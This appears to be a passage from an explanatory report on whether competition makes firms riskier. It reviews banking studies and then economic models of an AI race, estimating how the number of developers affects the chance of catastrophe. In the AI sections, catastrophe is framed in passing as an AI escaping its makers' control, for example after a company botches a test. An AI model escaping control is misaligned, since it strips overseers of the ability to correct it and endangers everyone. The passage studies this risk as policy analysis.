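A bank may gain when a rival fails, whereas the models so far treat rivals mainly as a drain on profits. Allen and Gale describe a model by Perotti and Suarez in which two banks share a market. If one gambles and fails, the other has the market to itself for a time. The chance of being the survivor gives each bank an extra reason to be careful, and would raise V in the no-gambling condition.

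A careful bank can inherit a failed rival's market only if it survives the rival's failure. In Gan's model of an AI race, no company survives a catastrophe, so none could inherit the market. A careful AI company would gain a rival's market only after an ordinary failure, such as a scandal or a bankruptcy.

Banks may also take risks to catch up. In another of Allen and Gale's examples, two banks compete for market share, which shifts a little each period and shifts more if a bank takes risks. If a bank that falls to zero can recover, the trailing bank takes risks because it has little share left to lose, while the leader plays safe. If falling to zero is permanent, the trailing bank loses this reason to gamble.

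### Do valuable banks take less risk in practice?

The charter value theory still influences officials. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) wrote that a valuable deposit business may reduce a bank's incentive to take risks, because it is "an economic asset that banks aim to protect".

Gianni De Nicolò, a co-author of the 2005 paper on borrowers' risk, challenged the idea that charter value makes banks careful in *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents* (2025). He studied a large sample of American bank holding companies (firms that own banks) from 1995 to 2023. A higher franchise value predicted less capital and a higher risk of insolvency, the opposite of what the charter value argument implies.

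De Nicolò then looked at two sources of extra profit, government guarantees and the power to charge more or pay depositors less than competition would allow. Both went with higher franchise value, but they give owners different motives. A bank whose value comes from loyal depositors loses it by taking too much risk, while a guarantee is worth more to a bank that takes more risk, because the government then covers more of its potential losses. The extra profits also went with higher operating costs, so some of the benefit of weak competition seems to be lost to inefficiency.

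These findings do not refute the no-gambling condition. De Nicolò tested several standard models of banking and found that, in these models, a bank with more to lose does have a reason to take less risk. But its other choices can offset this. A valuable bank might, for example, use its strength to borrow more and end up as close to failure as a weaker rival. The models can therefore produce an industry in which the most valuable banks are not the safest.

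The evidence comes from one country, and a bank's market value reflects investors' hopes as well as the profits it would lose by failing. Still, the evidence weakens the simplest argument for letting AI companies merge, which is that higher profits will make them careful. A high valuation gives a company a reason to be careful only if a disaster would destroy that value and the company didn't gain it by taking the risk in the first place.

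## What happened to bank failures when competition rose?

De Nicolò's findings are hard to interpret. A bank's high value may make it careful because it has more to lose, but the value may also come from risks that succeeded. To separate these effects, economists study events outside banks' control that exposed some banks to new competitors but not others. The United States had many such events because, for most of the twentieth century, each state decided which banks could open where.

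Few banks fail outside a crisis, so economists usually study warning signs such as thin capital, bad loans or a volatile share price instead of counting failures. Their answers depend a good deal on which sign they choose.

### Letting rivals in

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why American deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years and ran into serious trouble only in the early 1980s. The system charged every bank the same rate, which should have encouraged risk-taking from the start. Keeley suspected that limits on competition had kept bank charters valuable until deregulation let rivals in.

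Keeley tested this on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He took a high ratio of the market value of a company's assets to their value in its accounts as a sign of a valuable charter. Companies with high ratios held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors who could lose money in a failure thought these banks were safer.

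The early 1980s also brought very high interest rates and a deep recession, which hurt banks whether or not they faced new competitors. The pattern may not have lasted, because De Nicolò found the opposite link between charter value and capital in data from 1995 onwards. By then, international capital standards and stricter supervision may have left banks less free to choose how much capital to hold.

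A second group of studies looked at branches. In 1975 only fourteen states let banks open branches statewide, and twelve banned branches altogether. By the end of 1992 all but three allowed statewide branching. *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation* (Jayaratne and Strahan, 1997) compared each state's banks before and after the change, using 1978–1992 data and controlling for the national business cycle and lasting differences between states.

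Jayaratne and Strahan measured charge-offs, the loans that banks no longer expect to collect. A typical state's banks would have written off 1.2 percent of their loans a year with branching restricted, and 0.6 percent with statewide branching. Average loan rates also fell, from 11.5 to 11.1 percent. Letting in banks from other states seemed to cut losses further, to 0.4 percent, but this gain disappeared when they allowed for the health of each state's economy. In a 1999 version of the article, they added that some other ways of estimating the effect of branching gave a much smaller fall in losses, though still a meaningful one.

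The banks Keeley studied became riskier when competition rose, while the states Jayaratne and Strahan studied had fewer bad loans. Both findings can be true. Jayaratne and Strahan attribute most of the improvement to better banks growing at the expense of weaker ones, which the old rules had prevented. Suppose a state has two banks of equal size. One loses 0.4 percent of its loans each year and the other loses 2 percent, so the state's average is 1.2 percent. Branching then lets the better bank take 90 percent of the market. Competition also leads both banks to take slightly more risk, so their losses rise to 0.5 and 2.2 percent. The state's average still falls to 0.67 percent because most loans are now at the better bank.

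Loan losses are also only part of what makes a bank fail. A bank that halves its losses and its capital is no safer than before. Besides bringing in rivals, branching let a bank spread its loans over a whole state instead of one county, and that alone could have reduced losses.

### Measuring the pressure on each bank

Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, tried to isolate the effect of competition from everything else that happened in a state. They used the uneven removal of barriers to interstate banking from 1982 to 1995. Some states opened to banks from every other state, while others signed deals with particular states, and the dates differed for each pair. California, for example, let in banks from Arizona, Oregon, Texas and three other states in 1987, from Idaho in 1988, and from Nevada and New Mexico in 1989.

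Jiang and colleagues also used distance to measure how much new competition each bank faced. Banks tend to expand into places near their headquarters, so when California opened to Arizona, banks in southern California faced a larger increase in competition than banks in the north. For each bank and year, the researchers listed the states whose banks could enter and gave nearer states more weight. They could then compare two banks in the same state and year, which shared the same economy, state laws and state officials.

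The study covered 446 listed bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995 and measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. Moving a bank from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competitive pressure raised this volatility by an estimated 50 percent or so. The measure is a logarithm, so the exact increase is closer to 60 percent. The shares also lost more on their worst days and fell further when the whole market was falling, which suggests that competition increased risk to the financial system as well as to individual banks. Profits and charter values fell, and the banks lent more to new customers and earned more from business other than lending.

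Corbae and Levine, in *Competition, Stability and Efficiency in Financial Markets*, repeated the test with slightly different controls and again found higher risk. Charter value fell by 0.5 on the same logarithmic scale, or about 40 percent. This supports Keeley's explanation, because the banks that faced more rivals had less to lose.

A weakness of this evidence is that it measures share price volatility rather than bank failures. Takeover rumours could have caused some of the volatility, since the new laws allowed outsiders to buy local banks, but such rumours should have raised share prices, not lowered them. The sample also leaves out small banks without listed shares, which made up most American banks.

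Jiang and colleagues also ran the older kind of test on the same companies, replacing their measure first with a marker for whether a state had opened to any other state, and then with the concentration of the state's banking market. Neither had a significant effect on risk. Someone with only the state-level figures would have concluded that competition made no difference.

### A town of 6,000

The banks in all these studies had deposit insurance, and some could hope for a government rescue because they were too big to fail. That makes it hard to know whether competition would also make firms reckless without such protection. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) studied this question in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, using records from the late nineteenth century, when the United States had no central bank, deposit insurance or bailouts. Most banks had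 a single office, so each town was roughly its own market.

Founders of a national bank had to put in a minimum amount of capital, which doubled if the town had more than 6,000 inhabitants in the latest census. When the 1880 census put a town above that line, new banks there needed twice as much capital, but existing banks did not have to raise any more. Carlson and colleagues could therefore compare existing banks that followed the same rules and differed only in how easily a rival could enter. They used the yearly balance sheets of every national bank from 1871 to 1896.

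In a 2018 draft, Carlson and colleagues reported that in towns with exactly one national bank in 1881, the higher requirement made a second one about 35 percent less likely to open over the next ten years. Some founders opened state-chartered banks instead, but towns subject to the higher requirement still ended up with fewer banks in total.

The protected banks behaved more cautiously. Their lending grew about 20 percentage points less over the decade, and they held more of their owners' money relative to their loans and less collateral from borrowers who could not pay. Around the Panic of 1893, one of the worst of the era, failure rates were about one percentage point lower among the protected banks, compared with an average rate of 2.1 percent. This is one of the few studies that measured bank failures directly.

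The protected towns had safer banks but slower manufacturing growth. Between 1880 and 1890, their manufacturing capital grew 28 percentage points less and their manufacturing output 20 points less, probably because firms found it harder to borrow.

Carlson and colleagues also examined just the banks that never got a new rival during the decade. These banks still lent more aggressively in towns where a rival could enter cheaply, and the difference appeared as soon as the census came out, before newcomers had time to open. They seem to have been trying to make their towns unattractive to newcomers.

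Towns that crossed the line had usually been larger or growing faster than those that stayed below it, so the two groups might have developed differently anyway. Carlson and colleagues adjusted for population and growth, and compared towns in the same county. Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition"*, reran the published analysis and reproduced all of its results. When they varied the method, they mostly got the same findings, although the choice of cities and control variables made some difference.

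Two parts of this study apply to AI better than most banking evidence does. First, the banks took more risk under competition even though nobody had promised to cover their losses, so the absence of deposit insurance for AI developers is no reason to dismiss the fragility view. Second, the threat of a rival alone changed the banks' behaviour. If AI companies respond the same way, merging two leaders would do little to reduce their risk-taking while several other developers remain less than a year behind.

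### Comparing whole countries

Economists have to compare countries to learn how national rules or the overall structure of a banking system affect its safety, because within one country these are the same for every bank or vary only a little.

Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2006) studied 69 countries from 1980 to 1997. They found fewer banking crises in countries with concentrated banking systems, and also in countries whose rules made it easier for banks to compete.

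Schaeck, Čihák and Wolfe measured competition more directly in 2009, using the H-statistic, which measures how much banks' revenue changes when their costs rise. If costs rise by 10 percent in a highly competitive market, banks have no spare profit to absorb the increase, so prices rise. Some banks leave, and the revenue of those that stay also rises by about 10 percent, giving an H-statistic of 1. A monopolist already charges the most profitable price. When its costs rise, it raises its price further but loses so many customers that its revenue does not rise, so the H-statistic is zero or negative.

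Schaeck and his colleagues compared 45 countries from 1980 to 2005 and found that more competitive banking systems had fewer crises. *A Replication of "Are Competitive Banking Systems More Stable?"* repeated the analysis with many variations and found no statistically significant effect of the H-statistic, the study's measure of competition, in any of them. The estimated effects were also too small to matter much. The results for concentration changed with the method and the definition of a crisis.

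Thorsten Beck returned to the question with Olivier De Jonghe and Glenn Schepens, and they asked where competition is most dangerous. They had data on 17,055 banks in 79 countries from 1994 to 2009, with two measures for each bank.

The Lerner index shows how far a bank's price exceeds the cost of providing a little more service, as a share of the price. A bank that charges $10 for something that costs it $8 has an index of 0.2. The national average ranged from about −5 percent in Thailand to 30 percent in Saudi Arabia. The Z-score shows how far a bank is from insolvency:

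Z = (return on assets + equity ÷ assets) ÷ volatility of the return

Suppose a bank earns 1 percent on its assets in a normal year, its equity equals 9 percent of its assets, and its return typically varies by 2 percentage points. Its Z-score is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5, so its return would have to fall by five times its typical variation to wipe out the owners' money.

Banks with more market power had higher Z-scores on average. In a country with average rules, a one-standard-deviation drop in market power went with a Z-score about 18 percent lower. The link was stronger in countries where deposit insurance was more generous, where regulators kept banks out of businesses such as securities and insurance, and where lenders shared more information about borrowers. With much more generous deposit insurance and much tighter limits on bank activities, the same drop in market power went with a Z-score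 37 percent lower.

Restrictions on banks' business are on that list even though regulators impose them to keep banks safe. Beck and colleagues suggest that a bank losing profits to competitors in its main market cannot move into another one, so the restricted banks may all end up making similar bets. Deposit insurance made competition more harmful, as the theory predicts, but competition also made small-town banks riskier in the 1880s, when they had no deposit insurance.

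Banks that were losing money and about to drop out of the data reacted more strongly to competition than healthy banks did. Beck and colleagues think these banks gambled because they had little left to lose. For AI, this suggests watching the weakest companies as well as the leaders.

One flaw in this study is that both measures include profits, so a bank that has a good year gets a higher Lerner index and a higher Z-score even if neither caused the other. Beck and colleagues ran the analysis again using only the volatility of profits to measure risk. Banks with more market power were still safer on average, but the effect was much smaller, and in almost half of the countries it vanished or reversed. Deposit insurance and restrictions on business still had an influence.

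### Why the studies disagree

Two of the differences between these studies probably matter most: how they measured danger, and whether they compared individual banks or whole banking systems.

| Study | What it compares | Sign of more competition | Sign of danger | Danger when competition is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeley | Banks | Lower market value relative to the accounts | Thin capital, costly uninsured deposits | Higher |
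| Jiang and colleagues | Banks in the same state and year | Banks from nearby states may enter | Volatile share price | Higher |
| Carlson and colleagues | Banks in similar towns | Cheaper to open a new bank | Thin capital, failure | Higher |
| Beck and colleagues | Banks in the same country and year | Smaller margin over cost | Low Z-score | Higher on average |
| Jayaratne and Strahan | States | Statewide branching allowed | Loan losses | Lower |
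| Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine | Countries | Easier entry | Banking crisis | Lower |
| Schaeck, Čihák and Wolfe | Countries | Revenue follows costs closely | Banking crisis | Lower, but not robust |

In this group, the studies that compare individual banks within the same market find that competition makes them riskier, while those that compare whole states or countries find that it makes them safer or has no clear effect. People often describe the split as one between American and international studies, but the table does not fit that description. Jayaratne and Strahan studied only the United States and found that competition helped, and Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens covered 79 countries and found that it mostly hurt.

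Studies can disagree partly because they compare different groups of banks. Suppose a state allows banking across its borders. Every bank in the state becomes 10 points safer on some scale of risk because it can lend in more places. The half near the border also become 4 points riskier because they face new rivals, so they end up 6 points safer overall. A researcher who compares the border banks with the others will correctly report that competition added 4 points of risk. Another who compares the state's average bank with the average bank in a state that stayed closed will correctly report that deregulation removed 8 points.

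Jiang and colleagues compared banks in the same state and year, which removed many possible sources of error but also any benefit of deregulation that all the banks shared. Their method is good for showing how a bank responds to competitive pressure, but much less useful for deciding whether a state should open its borders to out-of-state banks.

Bank failures can also strengthen the banking system. Carlson and Mitchener's *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability* examines a similar conflict in research on the Great Depression: states that allowed branches had lower failure rates, but individual banks with branches were more likely to fail. Using data on national banks from the 1920s and 1930s, the paper argues that branching increased competition and forced out weak banks, so the remaining banks were stronger when the Depression hit. A study that counted every exit as a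 sign of danger would miss this effect.

Comparisons between countries have their own problems. Corbae and Levine point out that a stable banking market attracts new banks, so stability can cause competition. Good regulation can also produce both, and a researcher who cannot measure it will attribute the stability to competition. Banking crises are rare, so even a sample of 69 countries over 18 years includes only a few dozen, and a few unusual cases can change the result. Jiang and colleagues cite another cross-country study, by Barth, Caprio and Levine, in which countries with higher barriers to entry had more crises, but consider it hard to infer cause and effect from such a comparison.

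Corbae and Levine list the 2006 study by Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine among those that support the fragility view, presumably because it found fewer crises in concentrated banking systems. But its finding about easier entry supports the opposite view.

For AI, studies of individual banks are probably a better guide than studies of whole banking systems, even though they miss some effects of competition. Banking systems gain from competition partly because weak banks fail and stronger ones take over their customers, and partly because large banks can spread their loans. Neither effect offers much protection against an AI catastrophe. Competition can safely remove a careless developer only if the developer goes bankrupt or loses its customers before it causes a disaster. The way firms change their own behaviour under competition does carry over to AI, and in the best-designed studies banks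 consistently take more risk when competition rises.

### Averaging the evidence

Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek tried to settle the disagreement statistically in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability: Much Ado About Nothing?* (2016), which combined 598 estimates from 31 studies. Since the studies used different measures, they converted each estimate to a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two things move together when other factors stay fixed. The average was close to zero, even after they corrected for publication bias, journals' tendency to favor striking results. They also found that results depended systematically on how researchers had defined competition and stability.

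Samangi Bandaranayake, Kuntal Das and Robert Reed checked this work in a paper that appeared in RePEc's *nep-ban New Economics Papers* (2019), a bulletin of new banking research. They confirmed the main result and found it again in 35 studies that the original had not included. They were less able to confirm the explanations for why studies differ, which changed with how they coded the studies and which statistical method they used.

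The near-zero average is therefore solid, but it is easy to misread. One can calculate a partial correlation from two numbers that most studies report:

r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df is roughly the number of observations. Suppose a study of 10,000 bank-years finds that competition raises risk, with an estimate three times its standard error. Few statisticians would attribute that result to chance, yet r is only 3 / √10,009, or about 0.03, which is negligible on this scale. It is small because many other things, such as recessions and bad managers, also make banks risky. A bank that suddenly faces several new rivals may still change its behaviour a great deal.

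The average also mixes studies of individual banks with studies of banking systems. If competition makes each bank take more risk and also removes the worst banks, the estimates will mostly cancel out, even if both effects are large.

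## Does adding a developer make an AI race more dangerous?

Economists can't compare AI developers on either side of a census cutoff, as Carlson and colleagues did with banks, so they use models. They specify what each developer wants, assume that each does the best it can given what the others do, and work out what changes with the number of developers. In nearly all of these models, adding a second developer makes the race more dangerous. The effect of adding a third or a tenth varies between models, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how a catastrophe starts.

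### The first model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, in which the first to finish takes everything. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one. Going from total safety to no precautions raises a team's score by only one point, so when µ is large, capability matters more than reducing safety.

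The teams also feel some enmity, e, towards each other. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, to 1, where it minds as much as it would mind a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. It also makes its own AI more likely to cause a disaster, by ε, but that matters only if it wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the cost balance when

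s = µ / (e × n)

When µ and e both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three and 80 percent with five. With more teams, each is less likely to build the winning AI, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster, but a little extra speed still helps it as much as before.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it can take only as many safety precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows. With the same numerical assumptions, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five, because the runner-up is usually closer behind when there are more teams.

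The result can reverse when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only teams that know they are weak cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 percent if µ is 6, but raises it from 56 to 72 percent if µ is 1. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging groups to merge would usually help, and that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

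Frontier developers are probably closest to the case where every team knows how far along the others are, since they release models often and outsiders rank them within days. They can still hide what they haven't released. But the model assumes that a team that loses the race can do no harm, however careless it was, and this matters when judging whether another developer adds risk.

### Two may be the worst number

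In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Mattias Polborn, an economist at Vanderbilt University, changed that assumption and got nearly the opposite result. In his model, each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its AI. Looser limits make a stronger product, but past some point that nobody knows in advance, the technology kills everyone. The developer with the loosest limits determines whether that happens.

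A developer gains nothing by being stricter about safety than its least strict rival, because that rival already determines the level of danger. In equilibrium, all developers therefore match the least strict one. They stop loosening their standards when even the most eager developer would no longer gain by loosening further alone.

With more developers, going further alone pays less. A slightly stronger product is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. The cost hardly changes, since a developer that dies in a catastrophe is no better off if there were many others. Polborn gives a formula for the chance of catastrophe in a simple case where the danger rises in a straight line as limits loosen:

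chance = 1 / (1 + [N² / (N − 1)] × [(1 + π/N) / (απ)])

If the most eager developer thinks winning is worth a tenth as much as staying alive (π = 0.1), and α, which measures how strongly the contest favours the strongest product, is 30, the chance of catastrophe is 42 percent with two developers (N = 2), 39 percent with three, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. A single developer has nobody to beat, so it would stay where it knows it is safe.

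The figures are for the best equilibrium. Polborn notes that there is always another, in which everyone drops all restraint because everyone else has.

The formula also holds fixed how much the most eager developer wants to win, but a newcomer could want it more. If a third developer joins two others and values winning twice as much as they do, the same formula gives a rise in the chance of catastrophe from 42 to 56 percent, and all three now behave as the newcomer would. Polborn's result therefore supports having more developers only if the newcomers are no more reckless than the rest, which nobody can guarantee when entry is open.

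### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In a later model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that more firms make the race riskier. The whole industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed in total. AGI arrives sooner, and the chance of doom once somebody reaches AGI is higher.

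In the model, reaching AGI also has positive expected value for the firm that gets there only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, but the firms still race. In UChicago Harris (2026), a summary from the university where two of the economists work, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

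Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm $100 billion, and otherwise earns its maker $20 billion. A firm with no rivals would expect to lose $4 billion (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4), so it would not build AGI. If a rival is going to build it, the firm expects to lose $20 billion by staying out, but only $12 billion by joining the race with an even chance of winning. It would still join if doing so raised the chance of disaster to 25 percent, because its expected loss would be $17.5 billion, still less than the $20 billion from staying out.

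In the model, more money or chips per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the conditional doom risk when the number of firms is below the critical size and raise it when the number is above. Dziuda explains that when there are few competitors, extra support gives them room to work on safety as well as new capabilities. Limiting computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few firms, as could subsidizing firms in a crowded one. Nobody knows what the critical size would be in reality.

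Another of the paper's results is that adding a cautious, publicly funded developer could make the race safer, because private competitors would respond by becoming more careful too. In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, a reckless newcomer makes the race more dangerous.

### The price of a month's delay

Gan uses a model to estimate the effect of each additional lab. The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A lab that spends more gets through the period sooner, but this leaves less time for safety research to accumulate.

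Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard, so a V of 8 percent means a reduction of 0.08. V is higher when labs are moving fast.

A lab that considers waiting a month compares V with what it would give up. Four quantities matter:

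- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, which is how much a lab loses by receiving its profits a month later.
- κ (kappa) is how much a head start helps. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is now the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718.
- π is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner as a prize. If the prize is worth Π and each surviving lab is worth B without it, π = Π / (Π + NB).

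If the labs are level, each has a 1/N chance of the prize. A month's head start raises this chance by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying by the prize, and dividing by what the lab can expect to own, B + Π/N, gives a gain of κ(N − 1)π/N. Getting profits sooner adds r. On the other side, the lab is responsible for only one Nth of the industry's danger, so waiting saves it V/N. It will accept the delay if

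V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

or, after multiplying by N,

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A month of delay is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds the right-hand side. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent and κ at 7.5 percent a month, and the prize at three times each lab's value without it.

| Labs | Nr | π | κ(N − 1)π | Hurdle, per month | Computing spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
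| 2 | 0.50% | 0.60 | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 0.50 | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00% | 0.43 | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

As labs join, the prize becomes a smaller share of the industry's value, but each lab has more rivals to take it from, and this second effect is larger. With four labs, each already uses as much computing power for capability as Gan's model allows, which reserves 5 percent for safety. Adding a fifth lab changes nothing because the other four cannot go any faster.

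With a single lab, the hurdle would be r alone, or 0.25 percent, the same as for labs that coordinate perfectly. In Gan's calculation, such labs take 69 months and run a 6 percent risk. So in this model each merger reduces the risk more than the one before. Going from five labs to four doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, but going from four to three cuts it by 6 percentage points, from three to two by 22, and from two to one by 47. Allen and Gale's banks had a similar pattern, with the last few mergers making the most difference.

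Gan took the 75 percent for three labs from the scenario, then chose the κ that would make three labs race at the speed the scenario assumes. Only the other rows are results of the model, and any error in that starting point affects them too.

With a starting figure of 25 percent, the hurdle for three labs falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month. The same formula gives about 1.1 percent for two labs, so removing a lab still slows the race, but there is much less danger to remove. With a starting figure below about 12 percent, Gan finds no value of κ that makes three labs choose the assumed speed, because even labs with no prize to fight over would go faster. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys don't assume an all-out takeoff, which should be more dangerous, but anyone who thinks the risk is that low even in an all-out takeoff cannot use the table.

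The fit also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months at full speed. Time spent with dangerous models then adds so much risk that getting through it quickly has some safety benefit in itself, and labs with the original κ race at full speed even when there are only three of them.

### Does each developer bring its own danger?

In the main version of Gan's model, the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, so adding a fourth lab splits the same danger into four parts instead of three. This isolates the effect on incentives, but it is an odd assumption, because a new lab is also a new place for something to go wrong.

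Gan therefore tries a second version in which every lab carries a fixed amount of danger, equal to a third of the original total. The hurdle becomes 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π. With the same numbers, it rises from about 7.5 percent for two labs to 8.3 for three, then falls to 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. With more than three labs, each becomes slightly more patient, because its chance of winning the prize shrinks while it bears the same share of the danger it creates.

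The hurdle is the same with five labs as with two, so each lab moves at the same pace in both cases. But five labs together create two and a half times the cumulative hazard of two. An official who looked only at each company's behavior would miss this increase. Gan found that total risk rose with every lab added, from one to five.

In both Polborn's first model and this version of Gan's, adding developers gives each one less reason to push ahead. This lowers the total risk in Polborn's model, where only the boldest developer's choice matters. In Gan's, the total still rises because the developers' risks add up.

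How much an extra developer adds to the risk depends on whether developers' failures are independent or shared. If five developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 23 percent. If they all use the same method, and it has a 5 percent chance of failing for everyone, the total is still 5 percent. An AI that escapes because one company botched a test seems closer to an independent risk, and a flaw in the way everyone trains their models seems closer to a shared one. The real danger probably includes both, so extra developers are unlikely to be harmless, since even a small independent risk grows with their number.

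### What if everyone published everything?

Gan also shows that the race in the model would end if every lab published its capability findings immediately. All labs would then share the same frontier, so no lab could get ahead by doing more research, and the prize would give none of them a reason to hurry.

The second reason for racing would also disappear. A lab's research would raise the danger for everyone and bring everyone's arrival forward in the same proportion, so each lab would weigh the danger against the benefit exactly as a single owner of the whole industry would. The hurdle would fall to r, whatever the number of labs, and the average research share would drop to 0.06 percent.

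Real publication would fall short of this. A lab that releases its findings four months late keeps a four-month lead, and with Gan's κ that still improves its odds against a rival by about 35 percent. Labs could also keep their best work private. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, could read whatever the labs publish. The model also treats catastrophe as AI that escapes its makers' control, so it doesn't cover people using published findings to build weapons. Open-weight releases come closest to the idea today, but a company can release a model's weights without revealing how it made them.

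Rivals can also learn from each other's launches. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each launch an AI now or test it privately first. Whoever launches first gains market share, which can push both to launch too early. But if their technologies are similar, one firm's launch also reveals whether the other's product is safe. When private testing is unreliable, each may prefer to wait for the other to launch, and both can launch later than would maximize their joint profits.

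This is the main exception to the rule that a second developer speeds things up. It holds only if a developer can withdraw an unsafe product after the first period with no further harm. That may be true of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. But a company cannot learn from a rival's mistake that kills everyone, so for the worst outcomes only the part of the model about early launches still applies.

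### Could one big developer go faster?

Vipra and Korinek (2023) point out in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that consolidation could speed up AI development, although the case for consolidation assumes it would slow it down. A few large companies earning monopoly profits would have more to spend on the next model than many companies with thin margins. The large companies might also have monopsony power, meaning they buy so much that they can dictate terms to chip suppliers and skilled staff.

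They also make the opposite argument, that competition may lead developers to skimp on safety research. They would prefer a responsible monopolist to "breakneck competition" because it would give society time to understand and regulate the technology. They do not try to say which effect is stronger.

The answer depends on what limits the pace of development, which in Gan's model is usually motive. A lab with twice as many chips, and no new reason to hurry, would devote half as large a share of them to research and move at the same speed. Extra chips make a lab faster only if it is already devoting as much computing power to research as it can. If the five labs racing at full capacity became four with the same total number of chips, each would have a quarter more computing power, and by Gan's formula for arrival dates the takeoff would take about 13.5 months instead of 14.6. In that case,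 merging would speed up the race, as Vipra and Korinek feared.

Real developers look somewhat short of that point. OpenAI could have shifted some computing power from serving customers to research, though it needed those customers to attract money for more chips. Investors have covered the losses so far, and competition has not left frontier developers short of funds. If investment became scarce, monopoly profits would matter more, and the argument for keeping the market divided would get stronger.

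A faster developer isn't always more dangerous, either. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree that extra resources bring AGI sooner, but in their model those resources also make AGI safer when there are few firms. Vipra and Korinek's argument holds only if the larger company spends its profits mainly on capability.

### One developer per country

A government can merge only the companies it governs. If the United States combined all its frontier developers into one, that company would still face developers in China, so the race would have at least two sides. A two-sided race is dangerous in every model so far.

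Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race of exactly this kind, between two states with one AI programme each. Deploying costs I. The AI is worth V and has a probability π of being safe. (This π is unrelated to Gan's.) If it fails, each state suffers a loss of D. The state that deploys second gets a share S of the value. The two payoffs are

first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

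second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so its size does not affect a state's decision about whether to be first.

Suppose the winner takes everything, deploying costs $1 trillion and the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. Each state would then rather deploy first than second if the AI is worth more than $1.25 trillion. If a disaster would cost each state $20 trillion, deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the AI is worth more than $6.25 trillion. Between those two values, each state expects to lose by deploying but does it anyway, because going second would be worse. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A costlier disaster widens the region, since a cost of $100 trillion raises the upper limit to $26.25 trillion and leaves the lower limit unchanged.

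The race is more dangerous when each state wants to prevent a disaster but trusts its own AI more than its rival's. Suppose each state believes that its own AI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent. If an unsafe AI would cause a $20 trillion disaster, each state thinks that going first would reduce its expected losses by $2 trillion. That is more than the cost of deploying, so each would rush to deploy its AI even if it had no other benefit.

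The size of the disaster cancels out in Tan's model because Tan assumes that a state can't reduce the danger by holding back when its rival is about to deploy something just as risky. The size would matter again if restraint by one state led to restraint by the other. Tan acknowledges that in another model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, both sides can hold back when they fear misaligned AI more than they value being first. The players in that model make this choice before the race starts.

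Other work on two-sided races is not much more hopeful. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, models a race in which the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but sabotaging each other is the dominant outcome. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. In the experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players often chose unsafe development even when the personal risk was at its highest setting. Because the players' lives were not at stake, the experiment mostly shows that a speed advantage is tempting even in a two-player race.

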